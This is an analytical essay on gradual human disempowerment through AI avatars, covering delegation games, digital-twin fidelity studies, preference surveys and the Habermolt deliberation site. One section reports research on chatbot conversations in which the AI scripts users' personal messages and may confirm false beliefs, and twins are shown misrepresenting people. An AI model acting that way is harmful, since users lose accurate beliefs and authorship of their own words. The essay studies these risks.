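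Not every dependence on AI is a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so even extensive delegation doesn't qualify if it is temporary.

### Where avatars fit in

An avatar differs from most of the AI in this argument because it acts on behalf of a particular person. Ruth would have no part in the rota if the hospital replaced her with software, but if her avatar attends the meetings, she still has the job and the decisions are still made in her name. Avatars may therefore look like a way for people to stay involved.

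Teams of people and avatars may also be a step toward replacing the people. If an avatar handles Ruth's meetings for a year, the hospital can see that it could buy the same software without employing her. Her name on a decision also doesn't guarantee that the decision reflects what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams express their human members' values poorly but still outperform people working unaided, a growing share of important work will depart from what people value, even though every team includes a person.

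Ruth could avoid all this by going to her meetings herself. The trouble is that she might do worse if she did.

### The delegation game

Suppose Ruth and Daniel, who plans the rota for another ward, meet each week to share out a pool of temporary nurses. Each can go in person or send an avatar. The numbers below are illustrative. Ruth's result comes first in each pair, and a higher number means a better week.

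| | Daniel goes in person | Daniel sends an avatar |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth goes in person** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ruth sends an avatar** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When both go, they divide the nurses fairly and hear about each other's problems, which makes it easier to ask for help in an emergency. If only Ruth sends an avatar, she saves an hour, and her avatar, which has studied two years of rotas, gets her the best nurses and leaves Daniel with the rest. If both send avatars, neither has an advantage, so the avatars divide the nurses much as before. Ruth and Daniel each save the hour, but they no longer talk, and they lose more from that than the hour is worth.

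Ruth doesn't know what Daniel will do. If he goes in person, she gets 3 by going and 4 by sending her avatar. If he sends his avatar, she gets 1 by going and 2 by sending hers. She does better by delegating either way, and so does he. They both delegate and get 2 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had gone in person. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has deceived Ruth or Daniel, and each avatar has done exactly what its user wanted.

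Whenever one person delegates in this game, that person gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so if both delegate, each ends up 1 point worse off. Suppose instead that the other person loses only half a point, perhaps because Ruth and Daniel have lunch together anyway and there are enough good nurses for both wards. Someone who delegates alone still gets 4, but the other planner gets 2.5. If both delegate, they get 3.5 each, which is better than the 3 they got in person.

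Which of the two cases is stronger depends on whether delegating helps a person more than it harms everyone else. That harm depends on how the avatar gets its results. If Ruth's avatar gets her better nurses by taking them from Daniel, her advantage disappears once he has an avatar too. If it finds deals that suit both sides, as in her bargain with the trumpeter upstairs, the other person may lose nothing or even benefit. The harm also depends on what people created by attending in person, such as the goodwill between the two planners.

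Ruth can't tell from her own results which game she is in, since delegating gains her 1 point in both. The harm is even harder to see in a large group. Suppose nine planners share the pool, and each avatar gains its principal 1 point but takes a quarter of a point from each of the other eight. Ruth's avatar does little harm to any one planner, but if all nine delegate, each gains 1 point and loses 2, as Ruth and Daniel did.

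Ruth and Daniel could avoid this outcome. They meet every week, so Daniel can respond to Ruth's avatar by sending his own the following week, and that prospect may keep both of them attending in person. They could also promise each other to attend. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which people choose how much to rely on AI and how much to check it. Each person's choice makes sense, but together the choices lower the standards of knowledge that everyone shares. Hila argues that communication and institutional norms can prevent this by committing people to one another. A hospital rule that planners must attend in person, for example, would change Ruth's choice at once. But promises and rules work only if people can tell who has broken them, and an avatar with Daniel's face and voice might be hard to detect.

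### Tests with groups of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen if many people's assistants faced dilemmas like this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three small language models write strategies for three games, with instructions to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. In one game, each player could keep a coin or put it in a pot, which was then doubled and split equally among all the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but a player gets back only half of each coin she puts in when there are four players, and about 3% when there are 64.

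The simulation had 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. Willis and colleagues scored the results on a scale from the worst total the group could have earned to the best. In groups of four, the users got 57% to 91% of the way up the scale, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games, and the users got only 4% to 23% of the way. Small groups probably did better in two of the games because some happened to contain only cooperative assistants, which earned enough for other users to copy them.

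However, the assistants were anonymous and couldn't communicate, and the users cared only about their earnings. Real avatars could negotiate, and Ruth might keep a considerate avatar even if she lost something by it. The simulation is a warning about settings where avatars can't make agreements, such as many online markets, but not about a weekly meeting between two planners.

An experiment with people suggests that delegation can also help a group, though the evidence is weak. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently, so a good trade could benefit both sides. In one round, players could let an AI trade for them. In the others, the AI could only recommend offers or comment on the players' own. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains on average.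 Groups that could delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the benefit is real, it may have extended to players who didn't delegate. Those who made all their own offers in the delegation round earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups. That difference could be due to chance, and some of these players may have made their own offers because they were good at bargaining. A benefit is still plausible, because people tended to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value. In terms of the game, delegation would then benefit others rather than harm them.

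Zhu and colleagues note that small, even swaps may build trust, which is of little use in a game that ends after nine turns. They found that 44% of the players preferred the AI that gave recommendations, and 19% preferred the one that acted for them. They worry that people will refuse to delegate because they want to stay in control, even though everyone would gain from delegating, which is the opposite of Ruth and Daniel's problem.

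*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes behavioural experiments in which people benefited from delegating to autonomous agents with limits on what they could do. It warns that inequality may discourage people from using such agents where they would help most. Together with the simulation, these results fit the view that the effect of universal delegation depends on the situation, but they don't show whether it is usually good or bad.

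### A representative for everyone

As part of the solution, Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people's interests and can keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. These delegates would be avatars, so the same technology is both a danger and a remedy in the argument.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more confident in the idea. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he thinks most of the problem would go away if everyone had a competitive and loyal AI representative before they lost their influence. The representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a bank would, warn her that a company no longer answered to its shareholders or that a government was about to escape its voters' control, and tell her when she seemed to be making a mistake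 by her own standards. Greenblatt would also require AI companies to let other firms retrain their models, so that these firms could compete to offer the most loyal representative. He called these proposals quick guesses and was unsure whether good representatives would arrive in time.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that states and companies would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. Today a tenant who sues a large company faces better lawyers than her own, but they are still people, and she may outwit them. Kulveit expects her cheap model to lose to the company's most expensive one. Researchers have started to measure how much people lose in bargaining when their agent is the weaker one.

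Companies would also find it easier to coordinate than citizens would. A firm's agents can share information and pursue one plan, while a million citizens' agents would each follow different instructions. Kulveit thinks representatives would help slightly, but that people also need something like a state whose institutions aim to empower its citizens.

A commenter on Kulveit's post proposed removing the inequality by having the government run an equally powerful AI for each citizen. Citizens could adjust their AIs to their own values, and the AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The commenter thought the government would have to ban an open market in representatives, because it would favour those who were already rich or who let their AI run with little oversight. Another commenter doubted that making the AIs equally intelligent would be enough, because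 the rich could still use strategies that need a lot of capital. A third expected citizens' AIs to coordinate far better than human negotiators, at least where the citizens shared values, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage.

The public scheme would protect citizens from a government that had stopped needing them, but that same government would run it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised this problem, suggesting that officials could first demand that every representative put the law ahead of its principal, and then rewrite the law. Another reply was that no single group holds all the power, so some powerful people would probably defend the scheme against others. That seems right for countries with independent courts and real opposition parties, but such countries need the scheme least.

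The same critic asked what a representative could do for a labourer whose work nobody needs. It can't bargain well for someone who has nothing to bargain with. This is a strong objection to Greenblatt's proposal if the representatives arrive late. But if they arrive while Ruth still has wages, savings and colleagues who could strike with her, a good representative could help her turn these into something lasting, such as shares or legal rights.

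Ruth's and Daniel's avatars are already equally strong, so equal representation wouldn't solve the delegation game by itself. The avatars could solve it by agreeing that both planners would attend in person, if each avatar could confirm that the other had kept the agreement. Ruth and Daniel would then get their 3 points back. Krier expects AI agents to reach this kind of agreement with little effort, and in this case the avatars would protect participation.

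### Whether institutions serve people now

Some critics reject the first step, the claim that institutions now serve people fairly well. They can cite *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from American politics between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with the wealthy or with organised interests, the majority generally lost. If institutions already serve a minority, citizens have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to defend it.

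The hypothesis can survive this criticism because it requires only that institutions that need people serve them better than they otherwise would. Gilens and Page's findings even strengthen one part of it. If votes have so little effect on their own, governments may provide schools and clean water largely because they need healthy, educated workers. But the critics' evidence also makes recovery look harder, since it suggests that voting would be a weak defence once workers were no longer needed.

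Historically, being needed has led to good treatment less reliably than the hypothesis suggests. Slaveholders depended completely on enslaved people's labour and treated them terribly. Many countries treat retired people well although they no longer work. They have votes, savings and working relatives to protect them instead. Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they are free to withhold what others need. This matters for Ruth because an avatar that agrees to every Sunday night gives the hospital her labour without giving her a chance to refuse.

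### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax it. People with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed, and would probably avoid the ones that visibly ruined their neighbours' lives. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to reach an agreement, and could have truthful AI advisers to warn them.

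On this view, the hypothesis is most convincing if AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what people want from it, or if a small group of people ends up with most of the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power even though AI is well aligned. Greenblatt also doubts that the process would disempower all humans, though he finds it quite plausible that it would concentrate power in a smaller group. He worries more about misaligned AI.

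Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on investments rely on the state more than workers do. Another reply pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that those formally in charge would stay in control, noting that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name although the King no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered his execution.

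The critics have the stronger argument about whether everyone would lose power. The people who own the AI companies have far more means to protect themselves than Ruth does, and Kulveit's examples show only that formal power can become empty, which doesn't make that likely for the most powerful people alive. But that wouldn't help Ruth, who rents her flat and owns almost no capital. She would lose her influence whether it went to machines or to a few hundred shareholders.

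### A problem people can see coming

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem is less urgent than a fast one. People might have no time to respond to an AI takeover or a coup, but they could watch gradual disempowerment develop, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help fix it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop the process.

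In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that have often changed the course of a technology. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Some people and companies, including Lou Shipley's students and Resy, are already declining to. But Jedlička expects this resistance to do some harm, and thinks that conflict over AI could be as disruptive as AI itself.

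These objections are persuasive against any version of the hypothesis in which people drift into powerlessness without noticing. They are weaker against the delegation game, where someone who notices the problem can't fix it alone. Ruth and Daniel may both realise after a month that they preferred the old meetings, but if Ruth goes back alone, her result falls from 2 to 1, so they have to go back together. Two colleagues can agree to that in one conversation, and a hospital could make it a rule for all its planners. Rival companies would need a law that bound all of them, and rival states would need a treaty that let each check whether the others were complying. Time helps only if people use it to make such agreements while they still have the influence to enforce them.

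## Whether people would hand over what they value

People would need such agreements less if they never delegated much that mattered to them. Sceptics expect people to give avatars their chores and keep what they enjoy, and think a life lived wholly through an avatar will remain fiction.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that AI's abilities may improve quickly, but that people and organisations will take decades to change how they work to make use of it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that this amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours.

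Their argument is mainly about the economy, while the claim that people will keep doing what they enjoy rests more on ordinary experience. Dishwashers, for example, didn't stop people cooking for their friends. On this view, Ruth would happily let her avatar deal with the letting agency, but she would write to her brother herself.

Use of AI has grown a great deal since 2024. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone by October 2025. This is evidence against slow adoption, at least of chatbots. But people may still be selective about what they use chatbots for, such as asking for a recipe but cooking the dinner themselves.

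### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do the whole thing. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly chosen task from each area. Answers ran from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

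| Area of life | Example of a task | Average answer (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Sorting receipts for expenses | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
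| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

The answers give the sceptics some support. Participants asked for AI to do an entire task in only 15% of their answers. For a mental health task, 32% wanted no AI at all, compared with 10% for a travel task.

On average, participants wanted AI to do about as much creative work as workplace tasks such as sorting receipts. If people keep what they enjoy, the average for creative work should have been far lower. Some participants may never have designed a game or edited a film, and so had no enjoyment to give up. Even for mental health, 68% wanted AI to do at least a little, and 10% wanted it to do everything.

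The high score for communication may not apply to a message like Ruth's apology. It covered five tasks, which were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, making appointments and dealing with customer service. Drafting messages comes closest, but its description mentioned only messages, emails and daily chat. The tasks also averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare one task with another.

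The survey also asked participants how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could fully perform the task. Those who worried more wanted to delegate less, as the sceptics would predict, but the effect was small. An extremely worried participant scored about 0.3 points lower on the scale than an otherwise similar one who wasn't worried at all. Someone who didn't trust the AI at all scored about 1.9 points lower than an otherwise similar person who trusted it completely. These are associations, and they come from comparing tasks within the same area of life, so they don't capture any tendency to guard a whole area. Still, if much of people's reluctance comes from distrust, it could fade as AI gets better.

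Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly asked to keep approval, review or the final say, while 48% asked AI to carry out the task itself. Participants were asked only how they would like AI to perform the task, so many may have taken their own authority for granted. Still, the answers are weak evidence that people would insist on keeping that authority.

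Participants would not pay much either. The median offer for a monthly subscription was $5, and about 30% of the answers were zero. That might slow adoption, unless companies give avatars away as they did with social media accounts.

Wheeler and colleagues discuss an earlier audit by Shao and colleagues (2025) of 844 tasks in 104 American professions. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. This fits the sceptics' view, but workers also have a reason to resist automating tasks they dislike, since they could lose their jobs. And employers usually decide what to automate.

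### What people already ask AI to do

What people do with AI is a useful check on what they tell researchers. *Who's in Charge?* reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations, looking for three ways in which one might disempower the user:

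- **Reality distortion:** she could come to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirms her suspicion that her family is spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** she leaves actions that express her values to Claude, such as what to write to him.

The analysis mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. The paper compares this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient. A doctor shapes what a patient believes about her illness and controls which drugs she can have, so he could easily lead her away from what she wants, but a good doctor doesn't. Likewise, someone who has Claude write to her sister may get a message that expresses exactly what she feels. Researchers can see from the conversation that she left the wording to Claude, but they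 usually can't tell whether the message misrepresented her, because the conversation rarely shows what she values.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations.

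Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, the subject of about 40% of all conversations. When people left actions to Claude, the subject was most often a personal relationship, and Claude most often supplied a complete script. Some users asked for romantic messages over 50 or 100 exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

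These figures count conversations rather than people, and they leave out everyone who never asks a chatbot about love, so they don't show that 8% of people have handed over their relationships. They do raise a difficulty for the sceptics, who sort life into chores that people dislike and activities that people enjoy, because a letter to an estranged brother is neither. It may matter more to Ruth than anything else she writes that year, and she may want help because it matters so much and she is afraid of getting it wrong. Potential for disempowerment was also more common among users who showed signs of distress, such as a crisis or isolation. People in that state may hand over something they value because they feel unable to do it themselves.

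Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 conversations from the main sample, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

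Only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs that users had acted against their values. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell Claude. But people can also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study had no comparison group of such people. Like Ruth, the regretful users felt that the words someone they cared about had received were not their own. Unlike her, they had a chance to read the message before sending it. An avatar that writes and sends messages by itself would remove that chance.

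### How seriously experts take the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that diminish human control. The definition lists feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as possible results.

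Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in this one. The panel didn't place it among the five most severe risks, which included cyberattacks and the concentration of power, or among the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. But on average, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

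In their written comments, the experts described the danger differently. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% on current trends, or 5% with practical steps, and held users primarily responsible for delegating badly. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm, the level below catastrophe, and pointed to suicides linked to reliance on AI for emotional support. A third feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off. Unlike the first, another expert held developers mainly responsible, since they determine how much autonomy their systems leave to people.

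These ratings are a poor guide to what would happen to Ruth. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to civil rights, but not the loss of some control over one's own life. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Most importantly, the experts were judging how much harm a loss of agency would do, not how much people would choose to delegate.

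### Habit, convenience and pressure

Nothing in this evidence suggests that many people want an avatar to run their whole lives. The sceptics are probably right about that for now. But the survey participants were judging imaginary agents, and they might want something different after living with a real one.

Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, by about 0.16 points on the scale. Using AI may have made them more willing, or people who were already more willing may have tried it sooner. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of user-rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose, even within the personal subjects where it was already highest. Users may have become more willing to defer to Claude, but different people may also have started leaving ratings.

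An essay published in November 2023 by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future describes how people might come to rely on an AI assistant out of habit. The assistant would whisper through an earphone, supplying an acquaintance's name at a party or a tactful phrase in a family dispute. Users could silence it at any time, but few would want to. They would learn to pause before speaking to hear its prompts, and would come to find talking without it embarrassing except among close friends and family. The essay's forecast has no data behind it, but it shows how people could give up something they value without ever deciding to, since they would lose almost nothing by accepting any one useful prompt.

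Convenience can also override a sincere preference. Ruth might tell a researcher that she would always write to her brother herself, and mean it. Then he writes to her at the end of her twelve-hour shift, and her avatar has a warm reply ready. The survey respondents said what they would want in general, but Ruth has to decide that night, when she is tired and writing the reply herself would mean making him wait.

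Other people's choices also put pressure on people to delegate. Ruth would rather attend her rota meetings herself, but she may lose nurses to Daniel's avatar if she does. Companies could unintentionally add to this pressure, because they often train models on users' approval, and users approve of conversations in which they defer. *Who's in Charge?* tested a model of the kind that companies use to predict which replies people will prefer. Across 360 invented prompts, selecting replies by the model's scores neither increased nor reduced the share that encouraged users to defer.

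Experience could also make people more cautious. Someone who regrets sending a scripted message may write the next one herself, and Lou Shipley's students were offered a double of him but still wanted to meet him. The analysis of Claude can't show which response is more common, because it covered each conversation separately, without tracking people over time.

A better test would ask people which parts of their lives they would never delegate, give them capable avatars for a year, and then compare their lists with what they had handed over. If a participant had listed writing to her brother and her avatar was doing it by the end of the year, sceptics who doubt that people would delegate what they value would have been wrong about her. The researchers should then ask whether she minded. If she didn't, they would still need to find out whether she had changed her view of what she owed him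 or had just got used to not writing.

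## Whether an avatar's acts remain the person's own

Even if the participant in that experiment didn't mind, the letters to her brother might not be hers. The avatar might say things she would never have said, or she might have stopped reading what it sent. Fidelity, meaning whether an avatar acts as the person would, is separate from supervision, meaning whether she checks and corrects what it does. Ruth's avatar could choose as she would for years without her checking anything. Responsibility is separate from both, because other people may hold a person to what her avatar does regardless of its fidelity or her supervision. The hospital could hold Ruth to a promise about Sunday nights that she would never have made.

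### Twins built from interviews

Researchers measure fidelity by building a digital twin of a person and asking both the same questions. In the best-known test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly resembled the population. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. To create each twin, the researchers gave a language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

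The people and their twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later the people answered them again. The twins matched people's first answers 69% of the time, while people matched their own first answers 81% of the time. The study's headline figure of 85% is the twins' score relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the twins got right.

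Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same relative measure, so the interview added only 14 percentage points. In games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interview twins predicted people's choices no better than the simpler twins did. This matters because avatars are more likely to spend a person's money than to answer attitude surveys.

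### Closer to the model than to the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results in a larger test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions. In earlier research, these twins had scored 88% relative to people's own consistency, slightly better than Park's. The larger test comprised 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a particular job.

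The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If Ruth answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answered 6, the twin would score 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins captured differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
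| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Any difference in accuracy between twins given hundreds of personal answers and twins given 14 demographic facts could easily be due to chance. The personal answers did improve the correlation, although 0.2 is still weak. The twins might therefore correctly show that Ruth distrusts hiring algorithms more than her neighbour does, but be wrong about how much each of them distrusts the algorithms. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own.

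The errors followed patterns. The twins varied less than people did, knew more facts and expressed more trust in others. They also tended to give more socially acceptable answers. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. An avatar with the same faults might agree to the Sundays more readily than Ruth would and apologise to her brother more graciously. He might prefer that apology, but it would give him a false idea of how she feels.

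Better models may not solve this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither outperformed the older GPT-4.1. Greater intelligence could even make it harder to reproduce a particular person's mistakes. The models of late 2026 are stronger still, and someone would have to run the same test on them to learn whether they do better.

An avatar like Ruth's would learn from her messages rather than from a questionnaire. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested something similar by giving four older models people's social media posts and asking them to answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and longer samples didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. An avatar like this would represent an unusually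 blunt or shy person less well than an average one, though unusual people may lose the most by sounding like everyone else.

### Telling an agent what one wants

Ruth could avoid some of this guesswork by telling the avatar what she wants, but people find that hard. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the traveller hadn't thought to mention layovers.

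In an experiment by Ellis and Huang, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received only a person's instructions, and another received only their 13 choices. The people then made 13 new choices. The agent with the instructions correctly predicted 71% of them, and the agent with the past choices predicted 74%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the past choices, so the main problem was that people struggled to describe what they wanted.

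People also couldn't tell which agent represented them better. When they had to pick one, they chose the more accurate agent no more often than chance. Helping to make an agent may not improve people's judgment either. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people developed agents through interviews, warns that taking part may lead them to trust the agents too much.

Lotteries are a simple case because only the prizes and the odds matter. Ruth's instruction to keep up with the family is much vaguer, and there is no second set of answers to score the result against.

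### Reaching the same decision

An avatar might not need to copy everything about a person to represent her well. Ruth's colleagues don't care whether her avatar uses her favourite phrases, as long as the rota comes out as it would have if she had been there. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a representative as faithful, roughly, if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present.

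They argue that requiring an avatar to copy a person's words is too strict a test, because many differences in wording have no effect on the decision. The test is also too lenient, because small differences can add up over a long discussion. If the avatar concedes a minor point that Ruth would have contested, the next speaker may build on the concession, and the meeting may reach a very different outcome.

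Jarrett and colleagues compare how good the outcomes are, on average, when the person takes part and when the representative does. Suppose the planners must choose between two rotas, worth 10 and 4 points to Ruth. If the better rota would win 70% of the time with Ruth there, she could expect 8.2 points. If it would win only 60% of the time with her avatar there, she could expect 7.6, a gap of 0.6. They make this comparison for every participant and take the largest gap across different decision rules and ways of valuing the result.

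Taking the largest gap is important. If the other eight planners already agreed, Ruth's avatar could argue for the opposite of what she wanted without changing the rota. The avatar would pass a test of faithfulness that used only that meeting, but fail one that also included a meeting where Ruth had the casting vote.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from groups of three to five people in Britain who had discussed political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual participants and concluded that such representatives were feasible.

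The definition works well for a rota, where Ruth mainly wants influence over the result. It works less well for speech meant to express what she thinks. If the avatar tells the council that she supports building housing on the car park when she opposes it, and the council would have approved the plan anyway, Ruth has lost no influence. But the council now has her on record as supporting a plan she opposes.

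### Changes of mind

Both kinds of test work less well when a person changes her mind. Suppose Ruth has been agreeing to cover extra Sundays for six years, and in January she decides that she has had enough for that very reason. Each time she agreed gives the avatar more reason to predict that she will agree again. Unless she tells it about her decision, her past choices will lead it to the wrong prediction.

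The way twins are scored can even reward this mistake. Park and colleagues compared their twins with people's first answers, so a twin that matched Ruth's first answer would get full marks even if she had changed her mind by the second week. Some people probably gave different answers the second time out of carelessness, but the method can't distinguish them from people who had reconsidered.

*AI YOU Town* (2026) accepts that an individual's twin has to model preferences that change. It proposes repeatedly updating the twin with new evidence about the person from simulated interactions. This could work if the person reviews the evidence. But if Ruth's avatar agrees to the Sundays on her behalf and then treats that agreement as evidence about her, it bases its later guesses on its earlier ones. It also has fewer new choices of her own to learn from as it does more for her.

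A very good avatar might predict the change. At the rota meeting, a nurse might describe nearly falling asleep on the drive home, and the avatar might correctly predict that hearing this would have persuaded Ruth to oppose the new night shifts. It would then vote against the shifts before Ruth herself opposed them. She might change her mind that evening after reading the summary, but if she didn't read it, she would keep her old view even though her avatar had voted against it.

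### Habermolt

Fidelity would matter less if people corrected their avatars' mistakes. In 2026, partly to see what would happen, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys launched Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she has chosen, it checks the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes a short opinion in her name and ranks the consensus statements that agents have proposed. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner.

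The user needn't be present for any of this, or even know about it. She can also direct her agent to a particular discussion, and it first interviews her about the topic. Afterwards she can edit or withdraw anything it has written, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions, chosen because it seemed likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within a deliberation were, with scores closer to 1 indicating greater similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents had instructions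 to admit when they had no clear idea of their user's position.

Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform. Low and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced their usual view of a topic instead of the user's, which would fit what Peng and colleagues found with twins.

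This evidence is limited. In the comparison, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, while agents wrote 766 from their notes. People who sit through an interview about a topic may already have more distinctive views on it. Visitors to an experimental website about AI deliberation are unlikely to resemble the public, and some may simply have agreed with one another. Similarity is also an indirect measure of fidelity, because opinions can vary and still misrepresent the people they are meant to represent.

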